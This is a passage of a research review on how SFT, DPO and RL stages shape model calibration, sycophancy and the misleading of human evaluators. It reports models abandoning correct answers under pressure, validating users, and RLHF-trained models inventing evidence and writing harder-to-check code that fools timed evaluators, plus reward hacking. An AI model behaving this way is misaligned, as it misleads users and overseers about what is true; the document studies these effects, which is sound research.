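Several studies from 2026 compare training methods more directly. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) used SFT, GRPO and DPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data from seven benchmarks. For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they defined confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks.

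| | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| ECE | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| AUROC | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.785 |

SFT did far better than GRPO or DPO. Xie and colleagues write in their summary that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, yet ECE fell under both, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. They attribute these two smaller falls in ECE to higher accuracy. The sizes roughly fit, since GRPO raised accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered ECE by 2.8, while DPO raised accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered ECE by 4.6. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show how GRPO or DPO would affect a well-calibrated SFT checkpoint.

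The SFT result also needs a qualification, because the training data included the question "Is this answer correct?" with the right reply. SFT therefore taught the model to assess its own answers as well as to do the tasks. Ordinary SFT data rarely include such examples. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are overconfident specifically when they assess their own answers.

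The difference in calibration affected a system Xie and colleagues built to look up documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. The starting model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. With the SFT model, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT system looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking them up for every question.

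*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also compares SFT with GRPO. GRPO improved accuracy more but left models overconfident, while SFT produced much better calibration, even on tasks unlike those in training. The study suggests why RLVR can't correct this overconfidence. By the time a model has written out its reasoning, it usually gives its final choice a probability close to 1. Training can reinforce only answers that the model samples, and hardly any of those have moderate confidence.

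#### From pretraining to RLVR

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to one model family at every training stage: Llama 3.1 8B and the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Tülu 3, which descend from it. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities and counted answers that scored at least 0.95. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

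| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.28% (63 answers) | 4.2% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% (258) | 8.0% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% (621) | 11.6% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% (852) | 13.5% |

Here the increase begins with SFT, which roughly quadrupled the number of confident errors. Much of the increase reflects a general rise in confidence, because confident right answers also became more common. The last column is therefore more informative. It shows that high confidence became less reliable at each step. A developer who tested a 0.95 threshold on the SFT checkpoint would have seen 258 wrong answers get through, but the same threshold would let through 852 from the released model.

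Average token probability is sensitive to wording, so it is a risky way to compare checkpoints. In a second family, based on Mistral-7B, confident errors went from 186 in the pretrained model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in longer sentences, and words such as "the official" have many alternatives, so they lowered the average even when the model gave the fact itself a high probability. The drop after SFT therefore doesn't show that SFT made the model cautious. Tülu 3's answers stayed at about three tokens throughout, so the comparison between its checkpoints is more trustworthy.

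The paper's main figure, a 10- to 35-fold increase in confident errors across five pairs of pretrained and post-trained models, is less reliable. The paper's tables list 38, 63 and 23 confident errors for what appears to be the same pretrained Llama model on the same questions. They are also inconsistent about whether post-training raised or lowered the accuracy of several models. Part of the increase comes from the chat format. Mistral-7B's post-trained version made 1,630 confident errors with its usual chat format and 864 with a bare question, compared with 63 for the pretrained model. Confident errors increase after post-training in all of these tables, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

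Resampling did not expose most of these errors. Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question that a post-trained model had confidently answered wrong, and 68% of the errors recurred as the same false name. Agreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in pretrained models and 0.51 in post-trained ones.

#### Confidence before and after reasoning

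In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems in three ways: SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and on-policy distillation, which trains Qwen to match the stronger model's token probabilities on text Qwen generates. They measured confidence by how sharply the model's probabilities concentrated on a few tokens.

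They first measured this confidence before the model had written anything, to see whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. On MATH500, their largest benchmark, the AUROC was 0.61 for the starting model, 0.58 after SFT, 0.73 after distillation and 0.26 after GRPO. A value below 0.5 means the GRPO model was usually more confident on problems it went on to fail than on problems it went on to solve.

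The ranking reversed once the solutions were complete. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the tenth in which the model was most confident and took the most common answer among them. Compared with a vote among all the solutions, this raised the GRPO model's average accuracy over four benchmarks from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. Towards the end of a solution, the distilled model became more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

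#### Where the studies disagree

The results conflict most clearly on SFT. It preserved calibration in Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral lineage and greatly improved it in Xie and colleagues' experiment, but it made high confidence less reliable in Tülu 3. The three SFT datasets taught different things. Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of question, where the argument about the loss applies most directly. Tülu 3's SFT data are a broad mixture, and the test covered obscure facts. The confidence measures also differ, and a model can assign higher probability to one wording without its samples agreeing more often on the meaning.

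Studies also disagree about whether reinforcement learning worsens overconfidence. Li and colleagues tested how well a model's confidence ranks its solutions, but not whether that confidence matches accuracy. A model can rank its solutions well and still be far too confident in all of them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that RLVR increased overconfidence on mathematics, but the models it tested were already poorly calibrated before RLVR, with an ECE above 0.3.

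The evidence is strongest that an objective that rewards good answers does not train a model to stay calibrated, and that DPO and RLVR usually leave it more certain than SFT did. The evidence does not show that an SFT checkpoint is well calibrated. Whether or not it is, a confidence threshold chosen on the SFT checkpoint may not suit the released model.

### What calibrated rewards repair

If the reward causes the problem, changing the reward might fix it. Leng and colleagues tried two changes to PPO. In the first, they trained the reward model further so that it preferred high stated confidence on preferred answers and low stated confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

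$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating full confidence adds one point to an answer that scores one point above average and subtracts one point from an answer that scores one point below.

On CommonsenseQA, the ECE of Llama 3 8B was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted score. Accuracy stayed at about 77%, and scores on two tests of general helpfulness barely changed. But the AUROC stayed between 0.56 and 0.58, so the model mostly became less confident overall, and its confidence didn't get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, where it got about 10% of direct answers right, its ECE was still 0.80.

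Both changes tie confidence to preference rather than truth. If the reward model overrates a wrong answer that people find convincing, the language model still gets a higher reward for stating it confidently.

Where a program can check answers, the reward can use correctness itself. A method called RLCR rewards an answer with

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The squared term is a proper loss, like the log loss in SFT. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% earns 0.27 on average and stating 60% earns 0.36, the highest possible. The model can raise its reward further only by answering more questions correctly.

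Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that this works only partly in practice. RLCR lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B but did not raise its AUROC. When they moved from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but average stated confidence fell by only 9.7%.

They trace the problem to the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. In three models, including Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B, fewer than 5% of answers came with a stated confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already produces it, so low values get almost no reinforcement even when they would earn more reward. Other rare behaviour, good or bad, is hard to amplify for the same reason. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a similar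 collapse in confidence stated before reasoning, where the estimates can settle on a few values early in training and never recover.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer receives a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that answer's correctness. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The SFT data contain equal numbers of answers for every target value, so low confidence is no longer rare. The model learns to state its confidence from all the answers but learns to reason only from the correct ones. Starting reinforcement learning from this checkpoint improved ECE and AUROC across 16 benchmarks and five calibrated reward methods, with similar accuracy.

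Researchers still disagree about whether calibrated rewards reduce accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that existing methods for jointly optimising correctness and calibration noticeably reduce performance, and proposes separate rewards for the reasoning and the confidence statement.

Developers can also use supervised fine-tuning to repair calibration after reinforcement learning, as Xie and colleagues did. The effect on accuracy depended on the source of the training answers. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 92.5% to 94.6% when the model learned from correct solutions it had written itself, but fell to 83.1% when it learned from the dataset's original solutions.

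## Which stage sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy means putting agreement with the user, or flattery, ahead of accuracy or sound judgement. A sycophantic assistant might withdraw a correct answer because the user objected, or praise a weak plan because the user is proud of it. Researchers have usually attributed sycophancy to preference optimisation, since people tend to reward agreement. In 2026 several groups tested that explanation on checkpoints from successive training stages and reached conflicting conclusions.

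### The usual account and early doubts

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues argued that preference data contributes to sycophancy, which they found in five leading assistants. In Anthropic's preference data, whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which of two answers people chose. Both people and preference models also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. If a reward model learns that preference, RLHF can amplify it, as the theorem of Shapira and colleagues predicts. OpenAI also cited its reward signals as a cause after it withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

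Studies disagree about whether models are already sycophantic after pretraining. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 Wei and colleagues saw it in Google's largest pretrained PaLM models and found that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, increased it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's pretrained models, they showed little or no sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the studies disagree partly because they measured different behaviours.

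Most sycophancy tests measure one of three behaviours. In a reversal test, the model answers a factual question, the user objects, and researchers count how often a correct answer becomes a wrong one. In an opinion test, the user describes their views and then asks the model to take a side on a disputed question, such as a political one. In a social test, the user asks for personal advice, and researchers record whether the model comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Only the reversal test has a correct answer to compare the model's response with.

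### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

The best evidence that preference optimisation increases sycophancy comes from a test of whether models abandon correct answers when challenged. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked each checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They followed each correct answer with 11 different objections, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." None suggested another answer. The SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer in 12.5% of cases, the DPO checkpoint in 31.6% and the released model in 33.0%.

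Human raters can't directly explain this rise, because they did not choose the preferred answers. In about half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Olmo 3's developers, who call this delta learning, assumed the student would learn something useful from the gap in quality. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues repeated DPO on each half separately. The rate of reversals reached 38.1% with delta learning and 21.1% with the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged.

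Their explanation starts from the reward that DPO implies. When one model, C, writes every preferred answer and another, R, writes every rejected one, the reward that best accounts for the labels is

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that each model would write the answer $y$. An answer scores highly if C is much likelier to write it than R is. DPO therefore pushes the student towards whatever distinguishes C from R, including traits that nobody meant to teach. One such trait is how easily each model gives in. Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers in 13.6% of these tests, compared with 0.6% for Qwen3-0.6B.

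If this is right, the two teachers' sycophancy rates, $s_C$ and $s_R$, should predict the student's. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of Qwen, OLMo and Llama models, and found that $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. For Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the logarithm is about 3.1. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, changed its sign and cut the student's rate to 0.6%.

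However, the reversed run also lowered the student's accuracy on MMLU from 56.3% to 39.3%, and two other students that learned to prefer Qwen3-0.6B's answers deteriorated in a similar way. Without those three students, the rates in the paper's tables still give an R² of about 0.6. Teacher size is a possible confounder, because the larger model in a pair is often more sycophantic. Two pairs in which the larger model is less sycophantic give conflicting evidence. Preferring OLMo 2 32B's answers to OLMo 2 7B's left the student with a sycophancy rate of 11.9%, while preferring the smaller model's answers gave 17.9%, which fits the sycophancy explanation. But preferring Qwen3-14B's answers to those of the slightly more sycophantic Qwen3-4B nearly doubled the student's rate, to 24.5%.

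Blank and colleagues could not find the sycophancy in individual examples. Only 4% of the pairs contain a conversation of more than one turn. A user corrected the model on a matter of fact in only 11 pairs, and the preferred answer never wrongly gave in. A language model scored every pair and marked agreement with the user slightly more often in the rejected answers (6.4%) than in the preferred ones (5.9%). When exactly one answer accepted a user's false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. These results are the opposite of what the usual account implies.

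Filtering out the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked most closely to the behaviour didn't lower the rate either. On random samples of the delta learning data, the rate rose with sample size, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000. Apparently each pair moves the student slightly towards Qwen3-32B and away from Qwen3-0.6B, and these small shifts add up.

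Comparing preferred answers with rejected ones also contributes to the increase. When Blank and colleagues ran SFT on the preferred answers alone, the sycophancy rate rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half of DPO's increase. Six other methods that learn from both preferred and undesirable answers raised it at least as much as DPO did. SFT makes the student imitate Qwen3-32B, whereas these methods can exaggerate the differences between Qwen3-32B and the weaker model. Still, the rise shows that SFT can also pass on sycophancy through answers that look harmless.

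### Sycophancy before preference optimisation

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion after testing three model families with all three kinds of test. The reversal test, SycEval, uses school mathematics and medical questions. The opinion test comes from Perez and colleagues. The social test, ELEPHANT, uses requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For preference optimisation, SmolLM3 was trained with a method related to DPO, and the other two families with DPO itself. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

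| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Reversal | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Reversal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
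| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint scores at least 92% as high as the model does after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The social scores are the best evidence that sycophancy comes mostly from SFT, because SFT raised them by 27 to 35 points and preference optimisation then changed them by at most four. The human answers included with ELEPHANT validated the user's feelings in 19% of general advice questions, compared with 84% for Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint.

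The 92% figure understates the later stages' effect on the opinion test, because a model that ignored the user's views would still score about 50%. Counting only agreement above that baseline, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint had 83% as much as its DPO checkpoint, and Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint had 68% as much as the released model. Most of Olmo 3's increase after SFT came from RLVR, which added 11.7 points even though it is not preference optimisation.

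Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers to opinion questions, then measured how far each training example pointed that way. SFT and preference examples scored about equally on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets. I give this analysis little weight, because the top datasets for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 contain mathematics problems about people such as "Mr. Johnson", who wants to weigh his cows or take his children to the pool. The measure may be detecting a cheerful or personal style.

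Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models that had already been through preference optimisation wrote much of the SFT data. An SFT checkpoint could therefore inherit sycophancy that began in another model's preference optimisation. Their tests show which stage introduced the behaviour in these three pipelines, but not where it first arose.

### What the October tracing papers add

Yao and colleagues followed 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. They separate how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it. The first quantity, the lead, is the logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer divided by the probability of the option the user suggests. The second, the push, is the amount by which the suggestion reduces the lead:

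$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p(\text{own})}{p(\text{suggested})} \;-\; \log\frac{p(\text{own} \mid \text{claim})}{p(\text{suggested} \mid \text{claim})}$$

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push from the user's claim is at least as large as the right answer's lead in log-probability. Suppose a pretrained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and the suggested one 0.20, a lead of 1.1. After post-training the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.005, a lead of 5.3. A push of 2 changes the model's answer before post-training but not after, even though the user's claim has the same weight in both cases. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, post-training made the typical lead between two and twenty times as large. The reversal rate can therefore fall because the model has become more confident, without it becoming more resistant to the user.

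When the claim came before the question, every pretrained model already gave more weight to some sources than to others. A professor's claim generally moved a model's answer further than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues checked ten comparisons of this kind across lineages and datasets, and the direction was the same in the pretrained and released models in 196 of 200 cases. Merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement, so part of that effect is not deference.

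The result was different when the user objected to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three pretrained models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained checkpoint gave in more often than its pretrained version, even on answers where the two were equally confident. The behaviour was already present after SFT. It then grew at every stage in OLMo 2, while in Tülu 3 it was strongest after SFT and DPO reduced it.

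Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, most of them saved during pretraining. Their main test uses short moral scenarios, such as someone putting peanuts in biscuits for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Huang and Cai count only how many more verdicts change after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

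That control matters for pretrained models, which often change their answers for no apparent reason. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B abandoned 46% of the planted verdicts after a neutral remark. Yang and colleagues' reversal test has no such control, so instability may account for some of the 78.4% for the pretrained Olmo 3. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because in Huang and Cai's test that model abandoned the planted verdicts 54 percentage points more often after a contrary opinion than after the neutral remark.

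Most of this effect appeared abruptly. When Olmo 3's developers began adding instruction data late in pretraining, the extra changes of verdict rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps. In Apertus v1 8B, the effect stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points at SFT. The K2-Horizon family showed it from its first released checkpoint. Across 29 lineages, the median change between the pretrained and released models was 11 points, with increases in some and decreases in others.

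The two papers don't fully agree about pretrained models. Yao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral by challenging the models' own answers. Huang and Cai planted verdicts that a model might never have given on its own, so a model that abandons one may sometimes be returning to the answer it would have given.

A third study supports a later origin. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer and a distracting argument. In four of five model families, the pretrained model switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 5% as many times as the released model. These are raw counts, so they also depend on how many plain questions the pretrained model got right. The exception was Qwen2.5, whose pretrained model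 switched about 1.5 times as often as the released one. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers used instruction-tuned models to filter and write some of the pretraining data. Their main comparison cannot separate SFT from preference optimisation, but according to Huang and Cai, the same paper finds that the internal signals for these cues in OLMo 2 are largely in place by SFT.

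### Why the studies disagree

Blank et al. and Yang et al. tested the same checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, so differences between models cannot explain their disagreement. The table breaks down their results as percentages, with Blank et al. in the first two rows and Yang et al. in the rest.

| Test | Olmo 3: SFT | DPO | Released | Tülu 3: SFT | DPO | Released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
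| Objection that names no answer | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Objection that names a wrong answer | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Rebuttal with a wrong answer, mathematics | 46.9 | 53.5 | 60.6 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| Rebuttal with a wrong answer, medicine | 86.7 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 79.6 | 69.9 | 71.9 |
| Avoiding direct guidance, general advice | 89.0 | 87.7 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
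| Avoiding direct guidance, user in the wrong | 65.8 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 83.2 |

Much of the conflict over Olmo 3 comes from how the objection is worded. On the same 1,000 questions, the model's reversal rate more than doubled during DPO when the user merely objected, but stayed near 97% when the user also named a wrong answer. The SFT checkpoint already reversed its answer almost every time the user named one, so the rate could hardly rise during DPO. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals always name a wrong answer, often with invented evidence, and half of them come before the question instead of after the model's reply. Their reversal test therefore omits objections that don't name an answer, the kind for which Blank and colleagues found the large increase.

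A limit of this kind can't explain the results on the mathematics questions, where the SFT checkpoint gave in 46.9% of the time. That rate rose by 6.6 points during DPO and another 7.1 during RLVR. The average over both subjects hides part of this rise because the medical rate fell. The social score also leaves out one of the largest increases in the social test, which Yang and colleagues report separately. When Reddit users had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong, DPO increased how often the models avoided saying anything direct, by 18 points for Olmo 3 and 16 for Tülu 3.

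The choice of questions probably matters as well. Blank and colleagues used only the questions that all 49 of their models answered correctly, about 7% of MMLU, and many of these were simple ones on general knowledge and school psychology. Every checkpoint was therefore tested on the same questions, but models are likely to hold such easy answers firmly, and Yao and colleagues found that models more often keep an answer after a bare objection when they hold it firmly. The 12.5% for Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint may therefore be lower than it would be on a wider range of questions. Yang and colleagues counted reversals on whichever questions each checkpoint had answered correctly, so a more accurate checkpoint was tested on a different and perhaps harder set.

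None of this explains Tülu 3, whose reversal rate fell during DPO in both studies, whether or not the objection named an answer. Yao and colleagues saw the same decline under a bare objection. The preference data is the best explanation. A GPT judge had chosen Tülu 3's preference pairs from the answers of many models, so no single sycophantic model wrote all the preferred ones. Blank and colleagues tested this by rerunning DPO from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint with different data. When they kept Tülu 3's prompts but had Qwen3-32B write the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the reversal rate under a bare objection rose from 11.4% to 27.0%. With Olmo 3's preference data, it rose to 28.6%.

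The first of those runs used the same starting model and prompts as the official one, and changing who wrote the answers reversed the result. I therefore doubt that the question of which stage causes sycophancy has a general answer. DPO can raise or lower the rate at which a model abandons correct answers, depending on the data. The evidence for an earlier origin is stronger for social sycophancy, because SFT produced the large increase in all three families.

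### Which kinds a test after SFT can reveal

Every kind of sycophancy in these studies was already common enough after SFT for an ordinary test to find it. Even the lowest rate, about 11% when the user simply objected, would produce five or six reversals in 50 conversations. Accepting a wrong answer the user names, matching the user's opinions and validating the user's feelings are mostly inherited from the SFT model, and their scores after SFT are a fair guide to whether the released model will share them.

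The size of the problem is harder to predict from SFT checkpoints. When a user simply objected, the SFT checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers at similar rates, 12.5% and 11.4%, but the released models did so 33.0% and 5.3% of the time. A developer could not have predicted from the SFT scores which model would give in more often. Much of the later evasiveness towards users in the wrong, and much of Olmo 3's later agreement with users' opinions, also did not show up in the SFT scores.

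An SFT test also only partly predicts which questions the released model will give in on. Huang and Cai recorded how strongly each checkpoint yielded on each of 240 moral accounts, then tried to predict the released model's pattern. They first predicted it from the checkpoint's answers without pressure and measured how much of the remaining error they removed by adding its answers under pressure. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the SFT checkpoint removed 53% of that error and the DPO checkpoint 92%. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, the SFT checkpoint already removed 89%. Pretrained models removed a median of about 3% across lineages.

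Other models trained from the same pretrained model are a poor substitute for the model's own checkpoints. In the peanut example, the user's contrary opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's chat model, though both started from Llama 3.1 8B. For Tülu 3 70B, Huang and Cai listed the 20% of accounts on which each model was most sensitive to pressure. 90% of the accounts on the DPO checkpoint's list were also on the released model's list, compared with 50% of those on the list for a related model with different post-training.

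## Wrong answers that convince human evaluators

Researchers can measure sycophancy with questions whose answers they already know, but the people who rate answers for training often don't know the correct ones. A 5,000-token story takes about 15 minutes to read, so a rater with three minutes to check a claim about it has to judge largely by how good the answer looks. Preference optimisation then rewards whatever makes a wrong answer look right. Similar raters evaluating the finished model will probably miss the same faults and record an improvement.

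The false approval rate, which is the share of a model's wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct, reveals this problem. Suppose a fifth of an SFT model's wrong answers come with a convincing argument and the rest with a clumsy one. Raters who can't check the facts approve two thirds of the convincing ones and one third of the clumsy ones, so false approval is 40%. Suppose also that they prefer a convincing wrong answer to a clumsy one 80% of the time, which gives it a reward about 1.4 points higher. With λ at 0.5, RLHF multiplies the odds of a convincing argument by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, and false approval rises to 60%. The raters judge each answer as they did before, but more of the model's wrong answers are now convincing. If half of all answers are wrong both before and after RLHF, overall approval rises by 10 points with no gain in accuracy.

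### A study with timed evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured false approval before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, based on the QuALITY dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, based on the APPS benchmark, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote a Python program. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

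Both models went through SFT and then PPO. For the reading task, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and a general one, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

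Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option to run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
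| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False approval after SFT | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approval after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts after SFT | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Change in overall approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed after RLHF, but with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged answers wrongly more than half the time. The rise in false approval was measured only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain it. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain it, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

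Human evaluators already often approved wrong answers after SFT. Checking their judgments of the SFT checkpoint against known answers would have revealed the problem, but would have underestimated its size after RLHF by 18 to 24 percentage points.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy improved, and false approval rose much less than under the flawed rewards. On the reading task, that reward did not improve the arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

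### How the wrong answers convinced people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The SFT model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the model defended one answer throughout, quoted passages that seemed to support it and made subtler causal errors. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed, citing those statistics as the reason.

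The programs became harder to read after RLHF, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the SFT model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and the RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 32.6%. The SFT program's clear structure let evaluators see that it had missed a condition. Evaluators could not follow the RLHF program, so they relied on three tests of their own, and the program passed all three.

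A classifier trained on a model's internal activations did little better than chance at detecting the RLHF model's errors. In earlier research, a similar classifier had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model deliberately built with a backdoor.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that these results came from a standard RLHF pipeline. They had planned to build on the experiment but found serious problems in its code.

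The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The policy received only about the first 500 tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 88.6% of the cut stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they reran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Since the policy usually could not work out the answer, better arguments were almost the only way to earn more reward.

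They then reran the reading task with the general reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and prompted the policy to reason before answering. In the original setup, reward had risen while accuracy fell slightly, which they call reward hacking. After the changes, reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy passed 70%.

When Chandna and colleagues went back to truncated stories but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. The full stories were therefore needed to raise accuracy, but the newer model or the prompts were enough to stop accuracy from falling as reward rose.

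They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Even if they did, people might accept fewer errors overall. In the rerun, accuracy rose from 49% before PPO to 72% after it, so wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 per hundred. If the false approval rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, evaluators would have accepted about 24 wrong answers per hundred before PPO and about 20 after it.

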